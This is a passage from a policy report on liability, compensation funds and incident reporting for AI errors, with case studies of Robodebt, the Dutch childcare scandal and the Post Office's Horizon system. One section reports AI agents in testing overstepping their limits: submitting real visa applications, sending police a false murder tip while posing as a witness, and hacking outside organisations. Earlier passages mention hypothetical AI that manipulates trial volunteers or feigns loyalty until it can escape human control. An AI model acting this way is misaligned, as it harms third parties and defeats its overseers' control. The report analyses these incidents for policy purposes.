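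Besides compensation, the risk of losing customers gives developers a reason to reduce errors. A hospital that finds too many missed tumours may cancel its contract. If ten more errors a year would lose the developer $900,000 in profit from cancelled business, that loss and the $200,000 from strict liability would together justify the $1 million of testing. Reputation matters less when the customer is not the person harmed. An employer may never notice that its hiring software wrongly rejects good applicants, and the applicants cannot switch to another supplier.

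Regulators can order a developer to run particular tests, which works even if nobody claims compensation, but they have to know which tests to order. Weil argues that leading developers understand their systems far better than regulators do, and that making developers pay for harm is the way to put that knowledge to use. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since regulators can require well-known precautions and liability gives developers a reason to look for others.

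### Companies that cannot pay

Neither kind of lawsuit deters a company from causing harm it could never pay for. Suppose a start-up has $5 million in assets and no insurance. Each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update will do $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. Checks costing $300,000 would remove the risk. But the company can lose no more than $5 million, so even if every victim sued and won, the checks would save it only $50,000 a year on average, and it would rationally take the risk.

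A legal cap on liability weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm above the limit, even if the company could pay for that harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear power companies owe after an accident. Weil thinks a cap like this makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, because it does nothing to prevent harm above the limit.

A levy or an insurance premium can solve the start-up's problem because the company pays it before anything goes wrong. If a fund charged the start-up $1 million a year and dropped the charge once the company carried out the checks, the company would spend the $300,000 on them. But someone would first have to work out that the risk was 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%.

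Compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if premiums do not reflect the precautions they take. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that road deaths rose by about 2% for every percentage point by which compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers. They attribute this to moral hazard, meaning that drivers who had bought insurance took less care because they no longer had to fear paying for a crash themselves. The estimate is less certain when limited to a shorter period around each change in the law. The finding is a reason to require insurance for AI only if insurers inspect the systems they cover.

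### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's punitive damages for near misses would make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for any company or insurer to cover. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate these people. But the case also shows that the company released a system that would deceive and coerce people, which could have done far more harm in another setting.

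Punitive damages for near misses can make up for the harm a company couldn't pay for only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and the company and its insurers could pay $5 billion. If there are 100 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages of $950 million for each would cover the remaining $95 billion on average. If there are only 10, the damages would have to be $9.5 billion each, which is also more than the company and its insurers could pay. For each award to stay within $5 billion, there must be at least 19 near misses for every disaster, or 38 if only half of them lead to a successful lawsuit.

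Nobody knows the real ratio of near misses to disasters, and it may be lowest for the most dangerous systems. Weil himself describes an AI system that pretends to serve its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would produce few or no near misses, so courts would have little or nothing to punish before the disaster.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that took reasonable care would not have to pay them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the people in the clinical trial received $5 million, punitive damages would usually have to stay below $50 million, a small fraction of the $950 million in the example. Courts may consider harm that nearly happened,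 but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuries to people outside the case. Weil's proposal is mostly about risks to such people. Congress could change the rule on recklessness, but not the constitutional limits.

A compensation fund could apply the same idea by raising a company's levy after a near miss. This would not require an injured person willing to sue, and the increase would not count as punitive damages. But the fund would still struggle to estimate how large the disaster would have been, and companies would still have a reason to keep their near misses quiet.

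Some of the risk would remain even if the damages were exactly right. Weil expects developers to spend too little on safety research however much they owe for their own errors, because competitors can use the results without paying for them. He suggests prizes and government subsidies for this research. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for harm in countries with strict rules, but courts there may struggle to collect from a company with no assets there. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine.

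## Does information about errors reach safety work?

A developer can fix only the errors it learns about. The hospital can stop using the scan tool or change how readily it marks an area as suspicious, but usually only the developer can retrain the model. Whether the patient sues or claims from a fund, the missed tumour will lead to safer care for later patients only if somebody tells the developer's engineers what went wrong.

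### The path of one report

At an American hospital, the radiologist who finds the tumour on the first scan may file an internal incident report, and a committee of senior staff may review it. State laws keep most such reviews out of malpractice suits, and a 2005 federal law protects reports that hospitals send to specialist patient safety organisations. This secrecy makes it easier for staff to be frank, but it also hides the review from the patient, and these laws do not require the hospital to send it to the developer.

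The rules on medical devices offer a more direct route. If the scan tool counts as a device, the hospital has ten working days to tell the developer that the tool may have contributed to a serious injury. If the patient died, the hospital must also tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator. The developer then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, which publishes most of the reports it receives. Patients generally can't use the hospital's report as evidence in a lawsuit, so the hospital risks little by reporting honestly.

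This route works only if someone at the hospital suspects the tool. Staff can see the mistake when a tool marks a healthy rib as a tumour, but when it misses a tumour, it leaves the image unmarked. A radiologist who looks back at the first scan may think only that a person overlooked the tumour.

Lawsuits and compensation funds create their own records of the error, but these often stop short of the developer.

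| Route | Who records the error | Who sees the record | What stays secret | How the developer learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US device report** | Hospital, then developer | Developer, FDA and, in part, the public | Patient's identity | The hospital must tell it |
| **US lawsuit** | Lawyers and expert witnesses | The parties, and the public if there is a trial | Documents under a court order, most settlement terms | Only if the patient or the hospital pursues it |
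| **New Zealand's ACC** | Patient's doctor, ACC staff | ACC and the patient, plus health authorities if others are at risk | Patient's medical details | Nobody handling the claim has to tell it |
| **Sweden's Löf** | Patient, Löf's medical advisers | Löf, the patient and the care provider | Patient's medical details | If Löf seeks its money back, or the hospital passes on the news |

### What hospitals learn from lawsuits

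Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, found that American hospitals had become more open with patients about errors despite the threat of lawsuits, although many doctors believe that fear of lawsuits keeps people quiet. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed more than 400 people responsible for risk, claims and quality in American health care, and interviewed some of them at length. Many hospitals were learning from lawsuits. Claims alerted them to errors that staff had never reported, particularly missed diagnoses and other mistakes whose effects appear late. Testimony and documents then added details that internal reports lacked.

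The missed tumour is this kind of error. Hospital reporting systems rely on staff noticing that something has gone wrong, and nobody noticed on the day of the first scan. The patient who returns a year later has a reason to ask questions. But Schwartz relied on what hospital staff told her about their own institutions, and did not measure whether patients suffered fewer injuries. Her findings also apply better to hospitals than to AI developers. Hospitals learn from malpractice suits because they are sued so often, but a patient's lawyer may settle with the hospital without ever contacting the developer.

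A single hospital might see a patient injured by a breathing problem under anaesthesia once in several years and put it down to bad luck. Anaesthetists learned more by pooling claims from many hospitals. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded malpractice insurers to let anaesthetists read their files on finished cases and complete a standard form for each. By 1990, Caplan and colleagues had analysed 1,541 claims, of which the largest group, 522, concerned breathing. Typically, the patient had received too little air, or the anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. In 85% of these cases the patient died or suffered brain damage, and the reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented 72% of the injuries.

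Monitors for oxygen and carbon dioxide became standard around that time, and deaths and brain damage fell from more than half of all anaesthesia claims in 1975 to about a quarter in 2000. Cheney and colleagues (2006) examined the closed-claims project's files and found that the fall appeared to be unrelated to the spread of the monitors, which weakens the case for crediting the project. The files also leave out operations that went well, so nobody can use them to calculate how often patients come to harm. The project is a good model for finding the causes of injuries, but weaker evidence that finding them made patients safer.

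### What lawsuits hide

Judges often order the parties in a lawsuit to keep company documents confidential, and settlements commonly forbid the claimant from discussing the terms. If patients at ten hospitals settle over the same fault in the scan tool, each patient's lawyer may think theirs is the only case. The developer knows about all ten, but regulators, other hospitals and the makers of similar tools may not.

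General Motors' faulty ignition switch shows how lawsuits can both hide a defect and reveal it. The switch could slip while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company settled several claims confidentially. Then the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in Georgia in 2010, sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer compared the switch in her car with a newer one. The switches differed because General Motors had changed the part without changing its number, which made the defect much harder to trace. The company settled that case too, in 2013, and began a recall the following February. It eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

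A developer that changes its software without changing the version number would create the same problem. The Melton case suggests that a determined claimant can find what a company's own staff have missed or ignored, but also that people may die while earlier settlements stay secret. Some states limit this secrecy. Since 1990, Florida law has barred judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and made private agreements to conceal one unenforceable.

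Fear of creating evidence can also prevent a company from learning from its failures. American courts reduce this fear somewhat, because claimants generally cannot use a later repair, such as retraining the scan tool, to prove that the company had been careless. But the rule usually does not protect the investigation that led to the repair. Companies often put lawyers in charge of such investigations, because the law keeps communications with lawyers confidential.

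In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods describe how this affects investigations of computer break-ins. Lawyers frequently told technical investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, and restricted who in the company could read the findings. An AI developer investigating a serious error is in a similar position. This evidence is more worrying than Schwartz's findings about hospitals, because lawyers may withhold information from the engineers who could fix the fault.

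### What funds do with their claims

A compensation fund hears about many more injuries than a court, so it ought to be better at finding patterns. New Zealand's ACC must by law warn the authority responsible for patient safety if treatment injury claims suggest a risk of harm to the public. It also publishes figures on treatment injuries and pays for prevention programmes. In Sweden, Löf uses its claims to choose safety projects. In its childbirth programme, which began in 2007, each maternity unit assesses its own practice, midwives and doctors from elsewhere visit, and the unit then agrees on improvements.

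Separating compensation from discipline should make staff more willing to help patients claim. Before 2005, ACC had to report findings of medical error to the bodies that license health professionals, so a doctor who supported a patient's claim might be helping to start a disciplinary case. The rise in claims after the 2005 reform is weak evidence that doctors became more open, because the reform also widened cover.

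Denmark offers somewhat better evidence, though from a reporting system separate from its compensation scheme. Since 2004, hospital staff have had to report harmful events and near misses, and neither employers nor the authorities may punish them for reporting. Reports grew from several thousand in the first year to well over 100,000 a year a decade later, partly because Denmark extended the system to family doctors, pharmacies and patients. A country that prefers lawsuits could copy Denmark's reporting system without creating a compensation fund.

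Evidence of fewer injuries is much harder to find. Davis and colleagues (2002) examined New Zealand hospital records from 1998 and found that 12.9% of admissions involved an adverse event, meaning harm from the care itself. In a similar study of two London hospitals, where patients could sue, the figure was 10.8%. The samples differ too much to draw conclusions from this gap, and most of ACC's prevention work came later. But 24 years of no-fault compensation had clearly not made New Zealand's hospitals exceptionally safe. Researchers have yet to show convincingly that using claims data from ACC or the Nordic insurers has reduced injuries nationwide.

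One reason may be that a fund can pay a claim without learning much about the error, especially if it has simplified its test to help patients. ACC needs to know that treatment caused the patient's injury, not why the radiologist and the tool both missed the tumour. Its file might record only the late diagnosis, the extra treatment and the lost wages. Löf has to decide whether an experienced specialist would have found the tumour, so its file should contain at least an expert's opinion of the first scan.

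A fund that doesn't record which software was involved in each claim can miss a faulty product. Suppose a fund receives about 900 claims a year for late diagnoses, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 30. If a faulty version of the scan tool causes 25 extra claims, the total of 925 is within normal variation. But suppose the fund records which software read each scan, and knows that this version would normally account for 36 claims, with a typical variation of 6. The 25 extra claims would bring that count to 61, a rise of more than four times the typical variation, so the fund would have good reason to call the developer.

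### How aviation separates safety from blame

In aviation, finding out why an aircraft crashed and deciding who should pay are separate jobs. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with help from the airline and the manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and federal law bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages.

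This protection covers the board's conclusions, including its view of the probable cause. Courts can still admit the facts its investigators collected, and families can still sue. Aviation was therefore able to learn from accidents without giving companies immunity. This is a useful precedent for people who want AI developers to disclose more but do not want to weaken victims' rights.

Another system collects reports of near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send in about 100,000 reports a year, and NASA removes the names before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting the mistake within ten days, unless the mistake involved a crime or an accident. NASA is well suited to this work because it does not license pilots and cannot punish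 them. If a report or an investigation reveals a defect, the FAA can order the owners of every aircraft of that type to fix it.

Protected reporting would suit a radiologist who realises that an AI tool has missed a tumour. It would do less for errors that nobody notices. A plane crash is obvious, and a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool sees nothing unusual.

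The AI industry also has no investigator with the board's power to demand evidence. An airline can't choose whether the board investigates it, or for how long. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, after its models broke into other organisations' systems. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

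### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had been taking actions on outside websites for months without the company's knowledge. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model sent one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had not processed any of them.

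In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip, posing as a possible witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), although Anthropic's own report gives the date as 8 October.

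The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to disclose the incident. But for most of that time, nobody at Anthropic had noticed it. The police hadn't either, because their system had treated the tip as spam. Kahn thinks Anthropic found the incidents only by going back through its agents' activity logs.

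Anthropic had discovered more serious incidents in the same way in July. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, in one case as early as April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that Anthropic found the incidents through this review rather than through a victim's complaint. The evidence had been in the logs since April, but nobody had searched for it.

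A letter to Anthropic from Congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's own report, which acknowledges that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between the models in late May, before the break-in. The team did not tell others how significant this was. Google knew that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' websites in May, but did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to a report that Bot Mutiny summarises.

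Anthropic acted promptly once it knew what had happened. It turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and it built tools that blocked all the disclosed actions when tested. A developer can fix errors quickly if it runs the model itself, keeps the logs and has a reason to read them. The maker of the scan tool may have none of these advantages, since the tool may run on a hospital's computers and the hospital may keep the logs. Anthropic, a leading AI company, overlooked its own agents' actions for ten weeks, so a small software company could easily overlook a missed tumour for years.

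### Who has to report an AI incident?

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October. It demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". But Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain in its statement what would happen to a company that failed to comply. It also did not say whether disclosures would be confidential or whether victims could use them in court.

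The defence official Emil Michael is now designing a reporting system for AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began 120 days of work on 15 October, ending in mid-February, and that its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Laws in Europe, California and New York already include reporting duties, though not all of these duties apply yet.

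| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality and use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** (postponed) | Providers, after a serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulators | Regulators must protect trade secrets |
| **EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models** | Providers, after a serious incident | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | Same protection for trade secrets |
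| **California's SB 53** | Frontier developers, after a "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Exempt from public records requests |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, after a safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Gives victims no new right to sue |
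| **White House demand of 9 October 2026** | All AI companies | Immediately | The government, those affected and the public | No published rule |

None of these rules has an equivalent of aviation's ban on using an investigator's conclusions in a damages suit. California's exemption stops a journalist from requesting a report, but a claimant's lawyer may still be able to get the underlying facts from the company through discovery.

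Reporting deadlines that start when a developer discovers an incident would not have exposed Anthropic's incidents sooner. A company that finds an error after 72 days and reports it within the next 15 has met a deadline like California's. A developer could even avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to search their logs regularly, and by starting the deadline when a reasonable search would have found the incident.

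High thresholds leave out many incidents too. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research centre GovAI, state officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU law does not require an independent investigation. GovAI observes that although several places already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

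In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's rules by calling for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents people build with them. They cite Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier companies might never see that worm, so requiring them to report incidents would not guarantee a report.

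The American laws in the table do not cover the missed tumour, because the scan tool is not a frontier model and the harm is far from catastrophic. In Europe, the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems will not cover most such errors either. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Even then, companies will report injuries from AI medical devices under the existing device rules, which generally allow up to 15 days, and will use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights. For patients, the device rules therefore matter more than any of the new AI laws. A wrongly rejected job applicant has no such existing rules, so the postponement delays the first real reporting duty for hiring software.

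The White House has since moved from threats towards incentives. On 12 November, task force officials recommended that federal agencies ease their liability policies so that companies would disclose more, according to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that the change would last at least 12 months and that officials thought existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information.

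This follows the same logic as NASA's system for pilots, but it protects companies only from federal agencies, so victims and states can still sue. Four days after the meeting, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a company's lawyers will probably give more weight to that lawsuit than to a regulator's promise. Extending the protection to private lawsuits would encourage more disclosure but leave victims worse off. Aviation's compromise looks better. Companies would have to hand over the facts, which victims could use, and only the investigators' conclusions would stay out of court.

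### What should a claims record contain?

Engineers need different information from the people who decide whether to pay. For the missed tumour, a useful record would include:

- **The product:** the developer, the deployer, the exact version and any settings the hospital had changed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, already lists developers and deployers separately.
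- **The input and output:** the original scan and whatever the tool displayed, including the score it gave the area around the tumour.
- **The human response:** whether the radiologist opened the output, and whether it changed the report.
- **The correct answer:** where the tumour was, and how many independent radiologists could see it on the first scan.
- **The harm:** what the delay did to the patient. This should be separate from the error, so that the record still counts a miss that happened to do no damage.
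- **The dates:** when the error happened, when someone discovered it and when the developer heard about it.
- **The exposure:** how many scans the same version had read, so that engineers can calculate an error rate, which the anaesthetists could not do with their files.
- **The fix:** what the developer changed, and whether the new version finds the tumour.

The score in the second field can help show how to prevent similar errors. If the tool gave the tumour a score just below the hospital's threshold for marking it, lowering the threshold might prevent the next miss. If the score was close to zero, the developer probably has to retrain the model on more tumours of that kind.

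A fund could pay the patient first and collect the technical details from the hospital and the developer afterwards. The engineers need the scan but not the patient's name. The fund could also keep the scans from all its past claims and run each new version of the tool on them before hospitals install it. These tests would show whether the developer had fixed the old errors and whether an update had brought any back.

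## What did redress for mass errors by government computer systems achieve?

The governments of Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have each had to compensate thousands of people for wrong decisions that relied on computer systems. These systems were simpler than today's AI. Australia's Robodebt mostly divided a year's income by 26, and Britain's Horizon was accounting software. Only the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from data. The cases are still useful because each system led to many wrong decisions, and both lawsuits and payment schemes followed. Governments set up the payment schemes after the scandals to make amends, unlike New Zealand's standing no-fault fund.

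### Australia's Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The process took each person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. But benefits depend on actual income in each fortnight. Suppose someone was unemployed for the first half of the year and earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits.

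People who could not explain the difference had to repay the supposed debt, and the government could take the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

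In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. Once the demands went out, people complained to journalists and politicians, and many won appeals at an administrative tribunal, but each win cancelled only one debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the government did not appeal against them, so no court had to rule on the whole scheme.

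Madeleine Masterton filed the first lawsuit in early 2019, but the government reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Lawyers had filed a class action a few days earlier. The government settled it in 2020 by agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The interest came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

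A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, then obtained thousands of documents, many of which the government had not handed over in the class action. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires claimants to show that officials knew, or did not care, that their actions were unlawful and would probably harm people. Two victims asked to appeal against the first settlement on this basis. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved the new settlement in June 2026.

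Most victims can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who lost money to an unlawful debt can get a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further evidence. People who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what they had paid, can get a fixed A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Relatives who became mentally ill because of a death that Robodebt contributed to can also claim, but only through an individual assessment.

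About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government expected the first payments before the end of 2026, and the court heard that the last should arrive by July 2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began. The government is also changing the law so that the compensation does not count as income, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. If it did count, it could reduce victims' benefits.

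In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. The benefits agency now receives payroll data that employers send each payday, so it has less need to estimate fortnightly earnings from a yearly total.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. For years, tax officials demanded a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own share. They also treated many parents as fraudsters. A self-learning model helped select applications for officials to check, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model made some parents more likely to be checked, but officials and a harsh reading of the law caused most of the harm.

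Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for families in Eindhoven, spent years challenging the decisions. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate parents, but it did not. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, eventually exposed what had happened.

Lawsuits helped less in the Netherlands than in Australia, because the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Under that rule, parents could prove that they had paid nearly all their childcare costs and still lose in court. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

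Under the payment scheme, parents who pass a quick first check receive €30,000, whatever they lost. The government also cancelled or paid many of their debts. Officials then examine the whole file and pay more if the parents are entitled to it. Parents with larger losses, such as a house or a business, can claim for those separately. During the full assessments, officials found thousands of victims whom the first check had missed.

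About 69,500 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report by the Dutch government. By the end of 2025, the government had assessed nearly all the applications, apart from those of parents it struggled to reach. But many claims for additional losses were still open in March 2026, more than five years after the first flat payments. The government told parliament that month that it was trying to speed them up by offering parents settlement agreements and preparing individual calculations for the most complicated losses.

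The tax authority no longer uses the risk model, and the law now lets officials reduce a demand in proportion to the error. In 2021 the data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for processing nationality data in a discriminatory way, but none of that money went to the parents.

### Britain's Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, had errors that could make money falsely appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office demanded this money from its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, and prosecuted many of them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with about 90 in the previous 11 years. The increase from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50 should have made people suspect the software.

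Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else had the problem. *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009, and the campaigner Alan Bates brought victims together. Accountants hired by the Post Office later reported problems with Horizon too, but the Post Office ended their contract.

Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that early versions of Horizon had been far from reliable and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish telling the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon. The Post Office settled for about £58 million. Most of this went to legal costs and the company that had financed the lawsuit, leaving the claimants about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each.

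The government has since financed several payment schemes. The largest, the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, is for subpostmasters who had to make up false shortfalls but had not joined the lawsuit. Another tops up the settlement for those who joined it, and people with overturned convictions have their own scheme. In each, claimants can now take a fixed sum or have their losses assessed. The fixed sum is £75,000 for most claimants and £600,000 for those wrongly convicted.

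By 31 July 2026 the schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Of this, £235 million had gone to people who took part in the lawsuit, almost twenty times what the group had kept from the settlement. Most of their money therefore came from a political decision, although their legal victory was very important.

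The Post Office stopped prosecuting subpostmasters over shortfalls. Horizon remained in use for years after the judgment, although Fraser found its later versions much more reliable. Victims of Capture, an earlier Post Office program, are still waiting for redress. The government has agreed to compensate them, but in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction based on Capture.

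### The presumption that a computer was working

From 1984, anyone who relied on a computer-produced document in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission thought this impractical and recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that computers work correctly unless the person challenging the evidence points to a possible fault. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the burden then shifts to the other side.

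A subpostmaster had to find evidence of a fault in Horizon, software that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could examine. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers argued that Horizon might be wrong and asked for more of its data. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021 along with 38 others, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

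People who have studied the scandal disagree about how much the presumption contributed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* treats it as closely connected with the convictions. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone cited it. Both could be right, because lawyers and judges who already assume that computers are reliable do not need to cite a rule. Abolishing the presumption would not by itself have revealed the Horizon bugs, because the Post Office could still have called a witness to vouch for the software. But the Post Office would at least have had to address whether the software was reliable, even if the defendant had not found a fault.

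Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence in early 2025 and suggested that any change should cover information software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an AI system's output, but not information a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her proposal, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

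She withdrew the proposal after the government offered to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime supporter of the subpostmasters, said this left in place the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable. He also quoted a letter from the minister about countries with stricter rules, such as Germany, where systems must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. The committee that writes the criminal court rules had computer evidence on its agenda in May, but only to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for using it (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026)). Arbuthnot wanted the government to look at civil cases too, such as a patient's negligence claim over a missed tumour, because new criminal rules would not apply to them.

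The presumption fits AI poorly in any case. Horizon was malfunctioning when it showed a false shortfall, but a scan tool can miss a tumour while working exactly as its developer designed it. Proof that the tool was operating correctly is therefore weak evidence that its result was right, and a judge who confuses the two will give that result too much weight.

### What brought the errors to light?

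All three governments or their agencies had internal warnings long before they acted. Better incident reports would not have been enough, because the people who received the warnings had reasons to ignore them. Robodebt was part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the Post Office needed its customers and branches to trust Horizon.

Individual legal challenges achieved little. Australian officials could drop one debt and keep pursuing the rest, and Dutch courts sided with the tax authority. When subpostmasters pleaded guilty to avoid prison, the courts had no reason to examine Horizon. Lawsuits became effective when many victims sued together and could afford to fight for documents. The Horizon claimants obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors, which no subpostmaster on trial had been able to get.

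Lawsuits revealed only part of the truth. The first Robodebt settlement ended the case before a trial, and the most damaging documents came out only because a new government set up a royal commission. Unlike a lawsuit, an inquiry does not end when the parties settle. But ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, so victims of an unpopular or little-known error may never get one. Victims of a private company's AI have even less chance of one unless the harm is very large.

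### Flat payments or individual assessment?

Fixed payments are faster than individual assessments when accepting one closes the claim. The administrator of the second Robodebt settlement expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027, about eight months after the court's approval. The individual assessments should take about 25 months.

Flat payments can also help people who choose an assessment, because they shorten the queue. Suppose 10,000 people claim, each flat payment takes two hours of staff time, and each assessment takes 60 hours. A hundred staff who each work 1,500 hours a year would need four years to assess everyone. If 8,000 people took the flat payment, the same staff could finish all the claims in about eleven months.

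The UK government (2025) reported that the Horizon schemes had paid about £892 million to just over 6,200 people by March 2025. The number of people paid more than doubled over the next sixteen months. The fixed offers probably explain much of the increase, though the Post Office had also written to thousands of former subpostmasters to invite claims.

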